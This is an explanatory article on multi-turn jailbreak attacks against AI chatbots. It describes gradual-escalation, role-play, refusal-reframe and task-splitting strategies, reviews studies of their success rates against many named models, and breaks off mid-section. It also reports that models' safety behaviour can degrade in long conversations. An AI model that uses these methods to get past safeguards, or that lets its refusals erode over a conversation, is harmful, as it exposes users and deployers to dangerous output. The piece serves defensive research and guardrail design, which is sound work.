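# Multi-turn attacks on AI chatbots: the security case for conversation-aware defences

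## What is a multi-turn attack on a chatbot?

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to get forbidden output from a chatbot over several messages, each adapted to the replies so far. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text in response. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, and companies that offer chatbots to the public add their own rules. Most models refuse most outright requests for harmful material, but many are more likely to comply when a user starts with an innocent question and moves on in small steps. Measured success rates vary enormously between models. Because each message can look harmless on its own, some security researchers argue that deployed chatbots need defences that judge the whole conversation.

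Researchers began publishing on multi-turn attacks against LLMs in 2024. In February, Cheng and colleagues published a paper on attacks through "multi-round interactions", and Zhou and colleagues published one on safety in "multi-turn dialogue". Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) include both among the 45 attack methods classified in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey). In April, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) presented the best-known method, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They tried it on ChatGPT, Gemini and other public systems, and built a tool that runs the attack automatically. On 30 September, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a warning to businesses on its website, *How Multi-Turn Attacks Generate Harmful Content from Your AI Solution*. Singh (2024), who wrote it for Enkrypt AI, a vendor with a commercial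 interest in the subject, referred readers to the Crescendo paper and outlined four ways such an attack could hurt a company.

### How a chat service builds its input

A language model keeps no memory between replies. The continuity that a user experiences comes from the application around the model, which stores the transcript and sends it again with every new message. (Some model providers do the storing and re-sending on the application's behalf; the model receives the same text either way.)

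That text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. A deployer is an organisation that builds a service on a model, usually one made by another company. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), system prompts contain rules of behaviour, operating limits and often credentials, all hidden from the user. The earlier turns follow the system prompt, and then comes the new message. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The application may also add documents it has looked up. All of this text is called the context. When a chatbot writes its fourth reply, the context includes four user messages and the model's three earlier replies.

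Li and colleagues write the process as a loop. For a single conversation it comes to three lines:

H₀ = C₀

rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

Here C₀ is the system prompt and any other starting text, V is the model under attack, qₜ is the user's message at turn t, rₜ is the reply, and Hₜ is the history after that turn. The sign ~ means that the model draws its reply from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different replies. In the second line, each reply depends on the whole history as well as the new message. In the third line, the reply is added to the history, so it helps determine everything after it.

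In a multi-turn attack, the attacker influences far more of the input than the newest message. Over ten turns, a user writes ten messages and can steer ten replies by choosing those messages well. The model receives all of this again as context, while the system prompt stays the same length. Crescendo, described by Russinovich and colleagues, exploits the model's own replies. The attacker opens with a general question and then escalates by referring to what the model has already written, which lets them point to the dangerous part of a request without spelling it out.

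Li and colleagues count an attack as multi-turn only if the attacker sends at least two messages and the target model actually replies to them, or if the attacker coordinates several conversations. A user who pastes an invented dialogue into one message has made a single-turn attack, however long the dialogue is, because nothing in it responds to the model.

### Where harmful output can be stopped

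Either the model or a guardrail can stop a harmful reply. The model can decline to write it, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects the input or the output and can block the reply. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, observe that closed models, which users reach only through the provider's service, typically rely on external defences. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have to depend mainly on internal safeguards, because whoever runs the files can leave out the external checks.

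In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested fifteen closed models for the network company Cisco, without a deployer's system prompt or content filters. Their figures therefore describe the models' trained refusals and don't show how a finished product with guardrails would perform. Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model. This may be right, but Cisco sells guardrails and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

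The model always receives the whole context, so its refusals could in principle take account of everything since the first message. A guardrail receives only what the deployer passes to it, which in the simplest arrangement is the newest message alone. If that message asks the chatbot to do the same again in more detail, the guardrail cannot tell whether the request is harmless, because "the same" refers to earlier turns it did not receive. A more accurate classifier would not help, since it would still lack those turns.

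Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes of monitoring. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, the current reply or the text immediately around them. A session-level monitor inspects the full history of one conversation. A cross-session monitor links several conversations and examines them together. A conversation-aware defence bases its decisions on earlier turns as well as the latest message, so it needs at least session-level monitoring or a running record that substitutes for the full history.

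### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful actions

A jailbreak is input that makes a model break the safety rules its developer or deployer set. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its deployer did not intend. The user may type these instructions, or a third party may hide them in a document the chatbot reads, in which case the user can be the victim. The system prompt and user input both reach the model as text in the same context. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* attributes the underlying weakness to the model's inability to reliably distinguish trusted instructions in the system prompt from untrusted ones in user input.

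Prompt injection has the longer documented history. The company Preamble reported the problem in GPT-3 to its developer, OpenAI, in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it publicly that September. Willison later published a piece titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites that piece and the earlier reports.

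Sources differ on how to separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) classes prompt injection, whether direct or through a third party's document, as "goal hijacking" and lists jailbreaks separately. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes lists of software risks, says prompt injection occurs when user prompts alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, a definition that covers most jailbreaks and that Cisco (2025) reproduced on a conference slide. Tests can also combine the categories. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, counted it as a failure if the model produced harmful content, revealed private material such as its system prompt, or bypassed built-in restrictions, so a single attack success rate from such a test can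 cover quite different kinds of damage.

An attacker can carry out a jailbreak or a prompt injection in one turn or spread it over ten.

Harmful content also differs from harmful action. A chatbot that only writes text does damage when somebody uses what it wrote. A chatbot with access to tools can issue a refund, change a record or send an email. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of a common standard for connecting models to tools, lists "excessive agency", meaning unsafe or unauthorised decisions by overly autonomous models, as a separate threat from prompt injection. The difference matters to defenders largely because of timing. Someone can review a bad paragraph afterwards and limit the damage, but a payment may have gone through before anyone opens the transcript. Research on multi-turn attacks has so far concentrated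 on content. Li and colleagues found that only a small and mixed part of the work they surveyed involves tools or media other than text.

### Five strategies, and what they have in common

Cisco's researchers sort multi-turn attacks into five families, which Chang and colleagues used first and Conley and Chang reused. Conley and Chang left out a sixth family, "artifact", because they had too few attempts per model to compare. They use "strategy" to mean an approach to the whole conversation rather than a template for one prompt. In the 2025 tests, the attacker was a language model, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rewrote its messages in response to the target's replies over conversations averaging five to ten turns.

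In role-play, or persona adoption, the attacker sets up a fiction or assumes a character and makes the request from inside it. The attacker is then asking the model to provide, as part of a story, something it would decline to give as advice.

In contextual ambiguity, or misdirection, the attacker uses vague or misleading framing to avoid stating plainly what the request is for. VentureBeat, reporting on the 2025 study, said this confuses safety classifiers, the programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable.

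In a refusal reframe, the attacker tries again after the model refuses, this time claiming a different identity or purpose. Research is a common pretext, and Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* mentions it among the standard framings.

In information decomposition and reassembly, the attacker splits a forbidden task into parts that look innocuous individually, then combines the answers or has the model combine them.

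Crescendo, or incremental escalation, is the gradual method that Russinovich and colleagues described. Each request goes only slightly beyond the one before.

These families overlap. An attacker can escalate inside a role-play, or respond to a refusal by splitting up the task. Li and colleagues think that sorting attacks by technique misses what they share, which is that the attacker organises a harmful intent across the interaction so that no single message exposes the full objective. They instead sort attacks into four categories by where that organising takes place. The attacker may shape the dialogue so that a later request seems to follow naturally from earlier ones, keep the goal fixed while revising the plan, run several related conversations at once and carry what works from one to another, or divide the task among isolated sessions and combine the results elsewhere. A method can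 fit more than one category; Crescendo appears in their tables as both dialogue-shaping and plan revision. Two reviewers who independently coded the 45 methods agreed on 40 of them, which suggests that people other than the scheme's inventors can use it, though some cases require judgement.

The scheme excludes persistence alone. Li and colleagues regard a multi-turn attack as different in kind from repeating or rephrasing one malicious request, and Cisco's refusal reframe is the family closest to such repetition. Cisco's five families describe attacks within one conversation, where a defence that reads the full transcript has all the evidence. That defence is limited when an attacker splits a task across several sessions, because each transcript is harmless on its own.

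### A shop assistant led off topic

Suppose that a kitchenware shop runs a chat assistant whose system prompt limits it to the shop's products. A customer first asks which of the shop's pans is best for fresh pasta, and then which pasta shapes cook well in the pan the assistant recommended. In the third message, the customer picks one of those shapes and asks where it comes from and what people there eat with it. In the fourth, the customer asks the assistant to turn that into a plan for a long weekend. The assistant writes a three-day itinerary for Liguria, including trains and restaurants, and the shop pays to generate it.

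A guardrail that checks the assistant's incoming messages one at a time would have to decide whether each one concerns the shop's products. The first two messages would pass because they are about pans. The third is about food, so a strict check might stop it, but a kitchenware shop has good reason to let customers talk about cooking. The fourth has no identifiable subject on its own, because "that" could be a recipe, a menu or a shopping list. The shop could set the guardrail to block every message that doesn't mention a product, but it would then also block the customer who asks whether "it" comes in a larger size. That question would be a false positive, a harmless message that a defence stops or flags.

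Someone who reads the whole transcript can tell that "that" means the food of Liguria. They can also see that the subject moved from a pan to pasta, then to a region, then to a holiday, each time through something in the assistant's last reply. They can compare the fourth request with the system prompt and see that it falls outside the rule, and they could have stepped in at the third request.

A guardrail on the output would also have caught this case, because an itinerary with train times is clearly off topic regardless of the earlier turns. The same is true of any attack that ends in a plainly forbidden reply. Li and colleagues' claim that turn-local safety mechanisms are "structurally insufficient" is therefore strongest for decomposition, where each reply is acceptable on its own but the replies together are not.

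The transcript does not show why the customer asked. They may have been testing the assistant for weaknesses or simply wanted to go to Liguria. Their motive does not matter for a rule about permitted subjects, because the assistant broke the rule either way.

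## Why do models that refuse a direct request give way over several turns?

Models may give way for four main reasons. Developers may have taught them to refuse mostly in short exchanges, so the training carries over poorly to longer ones. A model's earlier replies may make it more likely to keep complying. An attacker may divide a task into parts that are each harmless, so that the model never sees a request it should refuse. Or a longer conversation may give the attacker more attempts.

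If multi-turn attacks succeed mostly because they give the attacker extra attempts, the case for conversation-aware defences is weak, because a deployer could limit the number of attempts without inspecting transcripts. The other three explanations can operate together, and how much each one matters varies by model. The most useful experiments keep the content of an attack the same and change only how it is delivered to the model.

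### How far repetition alone can go

Because replies vary at random, a request that fails once may succeed the next time. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten, and the conversations in Cisco's 2025 tests averaged five to ten turns. An attacker would have the same odds sending each message in a separate conversation, so this increase doesn't depend on earlier turns influencing the model's response.

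The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If a model always complied with the same 5% of requests and always refused the rest, the average success rate would still be 5%, but repeating a request would not help. Most models presumably fall between these two cases, so the formula tends to overstate what plain repetition achieves. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts, because rewording can raise p.

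Some published comparisons don't separate the effect of gradual steering from the effect of extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts, and attributes the difference to gradual steering. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Gradual steering may have helped, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

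A fair comparison of multi-turn and single-turn attacks has to give both the same number of queries. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives each multi-turn method one conversation of at most five turns, and gives the single-turn methods roughly the same number of calls to the target model. One single-turn method rewrites its request up to five times based on the target's replies, but the target never receives the earlier attempts. The attacker can learn from failure in both cases, but the model has a history that might affect it only in the multi-turn case. If the multi-turn methods still do better, extra attempts are unlikely to be the reason.

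The definition of an attempt also matters. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success within one, five and ten trials, counting a whole conversation of two to six user messages as one trial. In its tests, some categories of request that seemed benign as single messages were much more effective over several turns. However, the wording differed between the single-message and multi-turn versions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the turns.

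### What happens when researchers cap the retries

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budget. The researchers ran five published attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests from a standard test set. They first ran each attack with its inventors' settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited all five to ten exchanges in total and three retries per turn, with no starting over.

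The success rates of three of the attacks fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target. Chain of Attack, one of the three, fell from 81.1% to 45.9% against GPT-5. Crescendo's success rate barely changed, and on GPT-4o its measured rate rose by five points. A "foot-in-the-door" attack, which starts with a small request and moves to larger ones, lost at most 7.5 points. Retries therefore explain much of the success of some attacks but very little of the success of others.

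The choice of judge could matter even more. The foot-in-the-door attack succeeded 86.8% of the time against GPT-4o according to its own judge, but 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues required three automated judges to agree. With both the limited budget and the three judges, Crescendo still succeeded 67.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5.

These last figures do not rule out the retry explanation, because Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, not with ten separate single messages. By the formula above, an 11% chance of success per message would be enough to produce 67% over ten independent attempts, and a 2% chance enough to produce 18%. But most messages in a Crescendo conversation do not ask for the forbidden material, so ten exchanges contain far fewer than ten real attempts, and each attempt would need a correspondingly higher chance of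 success.

Another of their experiments gives the retry explanation some support. They compared attacks that draw on a prepared pool of distinct strategies with repeated random runs of a single fixed strategy, and after enough runs the two did about equally well. A wide range of cleverly designed strategies may therefore add less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying.

### The same attack in one message and in several

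Another way to test the explanations is to deliver the same attack in two forms. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta this way. The researchers sent each attack both as one message and split across several messages that looked harmless individually. They labelled 382 cases by hand. On average, the single-message form succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn form 24.1%.

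Although the gap is only three points, some attacks succeeded in only one of the two forms. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that defending against one form does not guarantee protection against the other.

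The results for individual models call for caution because the 382 cases were spread over eight models, so each model's percentages probably rest on a dozen or so successes. Replies also vary at random, so some attacks would succeed once and fail once even if the researchers had sent them twice in the same form. The attacks used a code to disguise sensitive words, since undisguised requests had almost never worked in trial runs, and a model could not give a harmful answer if it failed to follow the code. Among the attacks that the models understood, the average success rates were 28.7% for one message and 36.1% for several.

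*Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found a far larger effect. The researchers split each of 520 harmful questions into two to four milder ones, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. They then tested five models in three ways: with the original question, with all the parts in one message, and with the parts spread over several turns. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful. The ranges in the last column cover the hand-made and automatic divisions.

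| Model | Direct question | Parts in one message | Parts over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 48–56% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 9.6% | 38–39% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 12.9% | 49–74% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 23–62% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 81–83% |

Dividing the question into parts but sending them in a single message raised the success rate from almost nothing to between 6% and 22%. Spreading the parts over several turns accounts for the rest of the increase. Extra attempts probably don't explain this further increase, because the conversations were so short. Three independent tries with the single message would raise the rate from 9.6% to about 26% for GPT-4 and from 21.7% to about 52% for Gemini Pro, well below the multi-turn results.

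The judging method may have exaggerated the difference. Zhou and colleagues assessed whole dialogues, and several full answers contain more text that could be marked unsafe than one answer to a merged message. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, marked only 4% to 20% of the same multi-turn dialogues as unsafe.

Later work, however, suggests that these attacks do not always depend on the model's earlier compliance. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took multi-turn attacks that people had written and that had already succeeded against some model. They merged each into one message, without any of the replies that a real conversation would have produced. Against four models, including GPT-4o, the merged attacks often did as well as the originals or better, by up to 17.5 points.

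The scoring in this study may favour the single message. Ha and colleagues judged only the final reply of each conversation, whereas the reply to a merged message answers all the parts at once. Their combined score also keeps the most harmful result from three merged versions, so the single message gets three attempts and the conversation gets one. Zhou and colleagues and Ha and colleagues each used a scoring rule that leaned towards the form they found stronger. Gibbs and colleagues labelled both forms by hand, and their results lie between those of the other two studies.

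### The same request with and without a history

Researchers can test whether earlier turns affect the model by removing them and keeping the last message the same. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) did this with 1,500 scripted scenarios of five messages each. It credits the question of whether the history is necessary to *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, August 2025). The model received either all five messages in order or only the fifth. An automated judge scored the replies and agreed with human judges 98% of the time.

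| Model | Illegal activities: last message alone | Illegal activities: with history | Offensive content: last message alone | Offensive content: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
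| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded about 32 percentage points more often with the conversation history than with the last message alone. The attacker makes the final request once in each condition, so extra attempts cannot explain the gap, and the history itself made a difference. It had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and only slightly more on Claude 3 Haiku. Those two models' low rates for the last message alone do not explain this, because GPT-4o Mini also started low, at 0.7%, and rose to 33.5% with the history.

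The GPT models complied with at least 71% of requests for offensive content even when they saw only the last message, so there is much less to explain in this category. Including the earlier messages lowered compliance for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, possibly because those messages alerted the models to the subject, but the experiment did not test this.

Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier replies together, so their result fits two explanations equally well. The model may tend to continue as it has begun, or the user's messages may have made the request seem legitimate. Keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies with neutral ones would better separate the two explanations, but none of the experiments described here does this.

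The evidence is better on how much history an attack needs. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks of up to five turns and removed the user's earliest messages. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the model wrote new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that gets about as far as the original attack.

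On average, about half the messages in an attack were enough for it to succeed. In the largest test, the 111 successful five-turn attacks needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three out of five. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. Because replies vary at random, testing an attack at several lengths gives it several chances to succeed, so the number of messages it really needs could be somewhat higher.

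Many of the opening turns therefore do not seem to wear the model down lastingly. As Wei and colleagues note, they may still have helped the attacker, who needed the model's replies to work out what to ask next. Some early turns would then be part of a search for a message that works, which is close to the retry explanation. The other half of the messages were still necessary on average, so success depends partly on the conversation history.

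Too much conversation history can make an attack less effective. When one type of attack had failed after five turns, five more turns with the full history raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points across six models, compared with 17.4 points when the attack continued with only part of the history. Finding the right part took extra queries to rerun sections of the conversation, so retries may account for some of the difference. The difference is also consistent with earlier refusals making further refusals more likely, just as earlier compliance might encourage more compliance.

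### Do safeguards weaken as conversations grow?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the vulnerability they found mainly to training. Developers typically fine-tune a model's refusals on examples with one user message and one reply. When testers hold longer conversations, they usually stay on a single topic. A harmful aim spread over several apparently unrelated questions is therefore unlike anything in the safety training. Developers also train models to follow instructions across many turns, which encourages them to comply. Zhou and colleagues inferred all this from published training practices in early 2024 and did not retrain a model to check.

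OpenAI has described a similar weakness in a setting that involves no attackers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which discusses ChatGPT users in severe emotional distress, the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

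The company is admitting a fault in its own product, which makes the statement more credible than a vendor's warning about someone else's. The statement also concerns people who were not looking for a weakness or splitting a forbidden task into parts. But it contains no measurements. "Long" also means many messages over an extended period, whereas the attacks in the experiments above often took five turns or fewer.

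*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) measured safety turn by turn. The test has 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, each with three to ten turns. Safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth, most of all for ethics and aggression. The published curves cover only one type of attack, which uses fallacious arguments.

It is hard to say how much of that fall comes from the length of the conversation. The dialogues were designed to move towards harmful content, so later requests were probably harder to handle safely than earlier ones. The histories also used prepared replies from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, so in most cases the model under test was continuing from answers it had not written. In the same study, gradually changing the topic from harmless to harmful was among the least effective of seven attack types, which suggests that a slow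 approach does not work by itself.

If training on short exchanges is part of the problem, training on longer ones should help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates meant to help the model use earlier signs of risk when interpreting later requests. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and it designed the tests to be difficult, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do suggest that training can reduce the weakness. OpenAI had not yet extended the work to areas such as biology or cyber security, which matter more for deliberate attacks.

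### What each explanation implies for defence

A limit on retries makes sense against attacks that rely on search. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, capping exchanges and restarts lowered the success rates of three of the five attacks by 12 to 36 points. The cap barely affected Crescendo, and it would not stop an attack that succeeds in two or three turns, as many of Zhou and colleagues' did. A deployer would also have to apply the limit across conversations, since an attacker could otherwise get more attempts by starting a new one.

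The evidence for checks that read the conversation history is strongest for models that behave differently when given one. These include GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini on requests about illegal activities, and probably the five older models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Claude 3 Opus may be another, but the sample was small. For GPT-3.5, Gibbs and colleagues found no attack that worked only over several turns, while Zhou and colleagues found a large multi-turn effect, so the type of attack matters as well as the model.

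Kumarappan and Mujoo propose that a safety system judge the final request again with the history removed, in case a harmless-looking history has led the model to misread it. This might work well for GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities, since the model almost always refused when the last message arrived alone. Like any check on a single message, it would fail if the last message only referred back to earlier ones, or if each part of a divided task was acceptable separately. A deployer could run it alongside a check that reads the history. Wei and colleagues' measurements suggest that the most recent two or three messages often contain much of what a check would need, at least for attacks of up to five turns.

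Different training would deal with the problem by changing the model itself. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku show that a model can still refuse when it receives the whole conversation history. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that Gemini's safety mechanisms are deeply integrated, but they could observe only its replies. Zhang and colleagues note that results from closed models may also reflect safeguards outside the model.

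Resisting a fixed script is also weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. When Wei and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash with an attack that adapts to each reply, the attack succeeded 46.5% of the time within five turns. The two studies used different requests and judges, so this does not show that Gemini became less safe. But deployers should not drop external checks just because a model, or an earlier version of it, did well against prepared conversations.

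## How often do multi-turn attacks succeed?

In tests that Cisco published in May 2026, multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. For the median model, about one attack in six worked. In Cisco's earlier tests of eight open-weight models, the average success rate was much higher, at 64%. Both studies tested the models without the guardrails a deployer might add. Cisco reported the results to two decimal places, but they are less precise than that.

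### Human attackers in 2024

In 2024, researchers still tested most defences with automated, single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead had people attack defences through multi-turn conversations. Using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time. Reported success rates for automated single-turn attacks against the same defences were below 10%.

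The resulting collection contains 537 multi-turn jailbreaks with 2,912 messages in total, an average of about 5.4 messages each. The attackers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models that had gone through "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove such knowledge.

The attackers in this comparison were people instead of programs and had several turns instead of one, so the result does not show how much the extra turns contributed. It does show that a low success rate for automated single-message attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will hold up against a determined person. Scale, which published the study, also sells red-teaming services.

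Many widely used tests still consist of single messages. Conley and Chang point out that HarmBench pairs one message with one reply, as does AILuminate, an industry test with more than 43,000 prompts. A developer that reports only these results has not published a success rate for multi-turn attacks.

### Eight open-weight models in 2025

Chang and colleagues published Cisco's first large comparison in November 2025. They sent each model 1,024 single messages, drawn at random from a private database of attack prompts. For the multi-turn test, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker, with 96 harmful goals for each of the five strategies. They also used it to judge the results, and counted each conversation as one success or failure, however many turns it took.

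| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
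| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The average success rate was 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, although in their own figures it ranges from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold.

Extra turns are only one possible reason for the increase. The two tests used different prompts, and only the multi-turn attacker could adapt to replies and try again. When Gibbs and colleagues sent the same attacks as single prompts and as conversations in 2024, the average gap was three points. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, may also have inflated the multi-turn rates. It was already an old model by 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' tests showed how much a lenient judge can raise a score.

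The sample size is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report a total of 499 conversations across all the models, but trying 96 goals with five strategies would take 480 conversations per model, so 499 may be the number for each model. If it really is the total, each model had only about 62 conversations, and a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way instead of about four. Most of the gaps in the table would still be too large to attribute to sampling error, but Gemma's ten-point gap might not be.

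Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety. They suggest that Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left more of the safety work to deployers. They inferred this from the developers' technical reports and did not test it. Another possible explanation is size. Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest of the eight models, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with 70 billion for Llama 3.3, so it may have been worse at following a long conversation to a harmful answer. But single-message attacks succeeded against it slightly more often than average, so it could produce some harmful material.

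### Fifteen closed models in 2026

Conley and Chang published the larger study, *Proprietary Problems*, on 27 May 2026. It covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model on average.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
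|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
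| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%.

A model's single-turn rate was a poor guide to its multi-turn rate. Single-turn attacks succeeded about 34% of the time against both Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Nova 2 Lite, but the two models were at opposite ends of the multi-turn ranking. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, yet both had single-turn rates below 3%, so a company comparing them on single-turn rates alone would have seen almost no difference.

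Success also depended far more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Across all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

### Models that did better over several turns

All three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the tests showed AI models to be much more susceptible to multi-turn prompts, which is true of models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 but not Nova.

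The Nova results do not show that longer conversations made those models safer. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal, and the two tests used different prompts. The single-turn set included ready-made manipulation templates, including one based on impersonation that succeeded 37.5% of the time across all models. A model especially vulnerable to such templates would do badly on single messages and could do much better against conversations that do not use them.

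A deployer using Nova Lite or Nova Micro would therefore address the larger measured weakness by checking individual messages. That would not be enough, because nearly a third of multi-turn attacks also worked on those models.

Cisco says in its summary of the study that models with wide gaps tended to come from developers whose public statements emphasise capability, while narrower gaps were more common among those that emphasise safety. Google doesn't fit this pattern well. Chang and colleagues had used it as an example of a safety-minded developer in 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap of all in 2026. Models from one developer can also differ a great deal, as with GPT-5.4 at 25% and its Mini version at 12%, so each model needs testing whatever its developer's reputation.

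### The effect of reasoning

Grok 4.1 Fast has an optional reasoning setting, which makes the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and that of single-turn attacks fell from 34.15% to 23.98%.

The multi-turn rate roughly halved, while the single-turn rate fell by less than a third. This may be because reasoning lets the model connect a request with earlier turns before it replies, but the study did not examine this, and one pair of results is not enough to conclude that reasoning helps models in general. More than four in ten attacks still worked with reasoning on, so Grok was still not safe.

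The finding means that a test result applies only to the configuration tested. Deployers often choose such settings for other reasons, such as speed or cost, and could make a chatbot much easier to attack without realising it. Cisco said it knew of no public benchmark or model card (a developer's document about its model) that captured variation of this size between settings.

### How precise are these rates?

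Every one of these percentages comes from a limited number of attempts, and another set of attempts would have given a slightly different answer. A common formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

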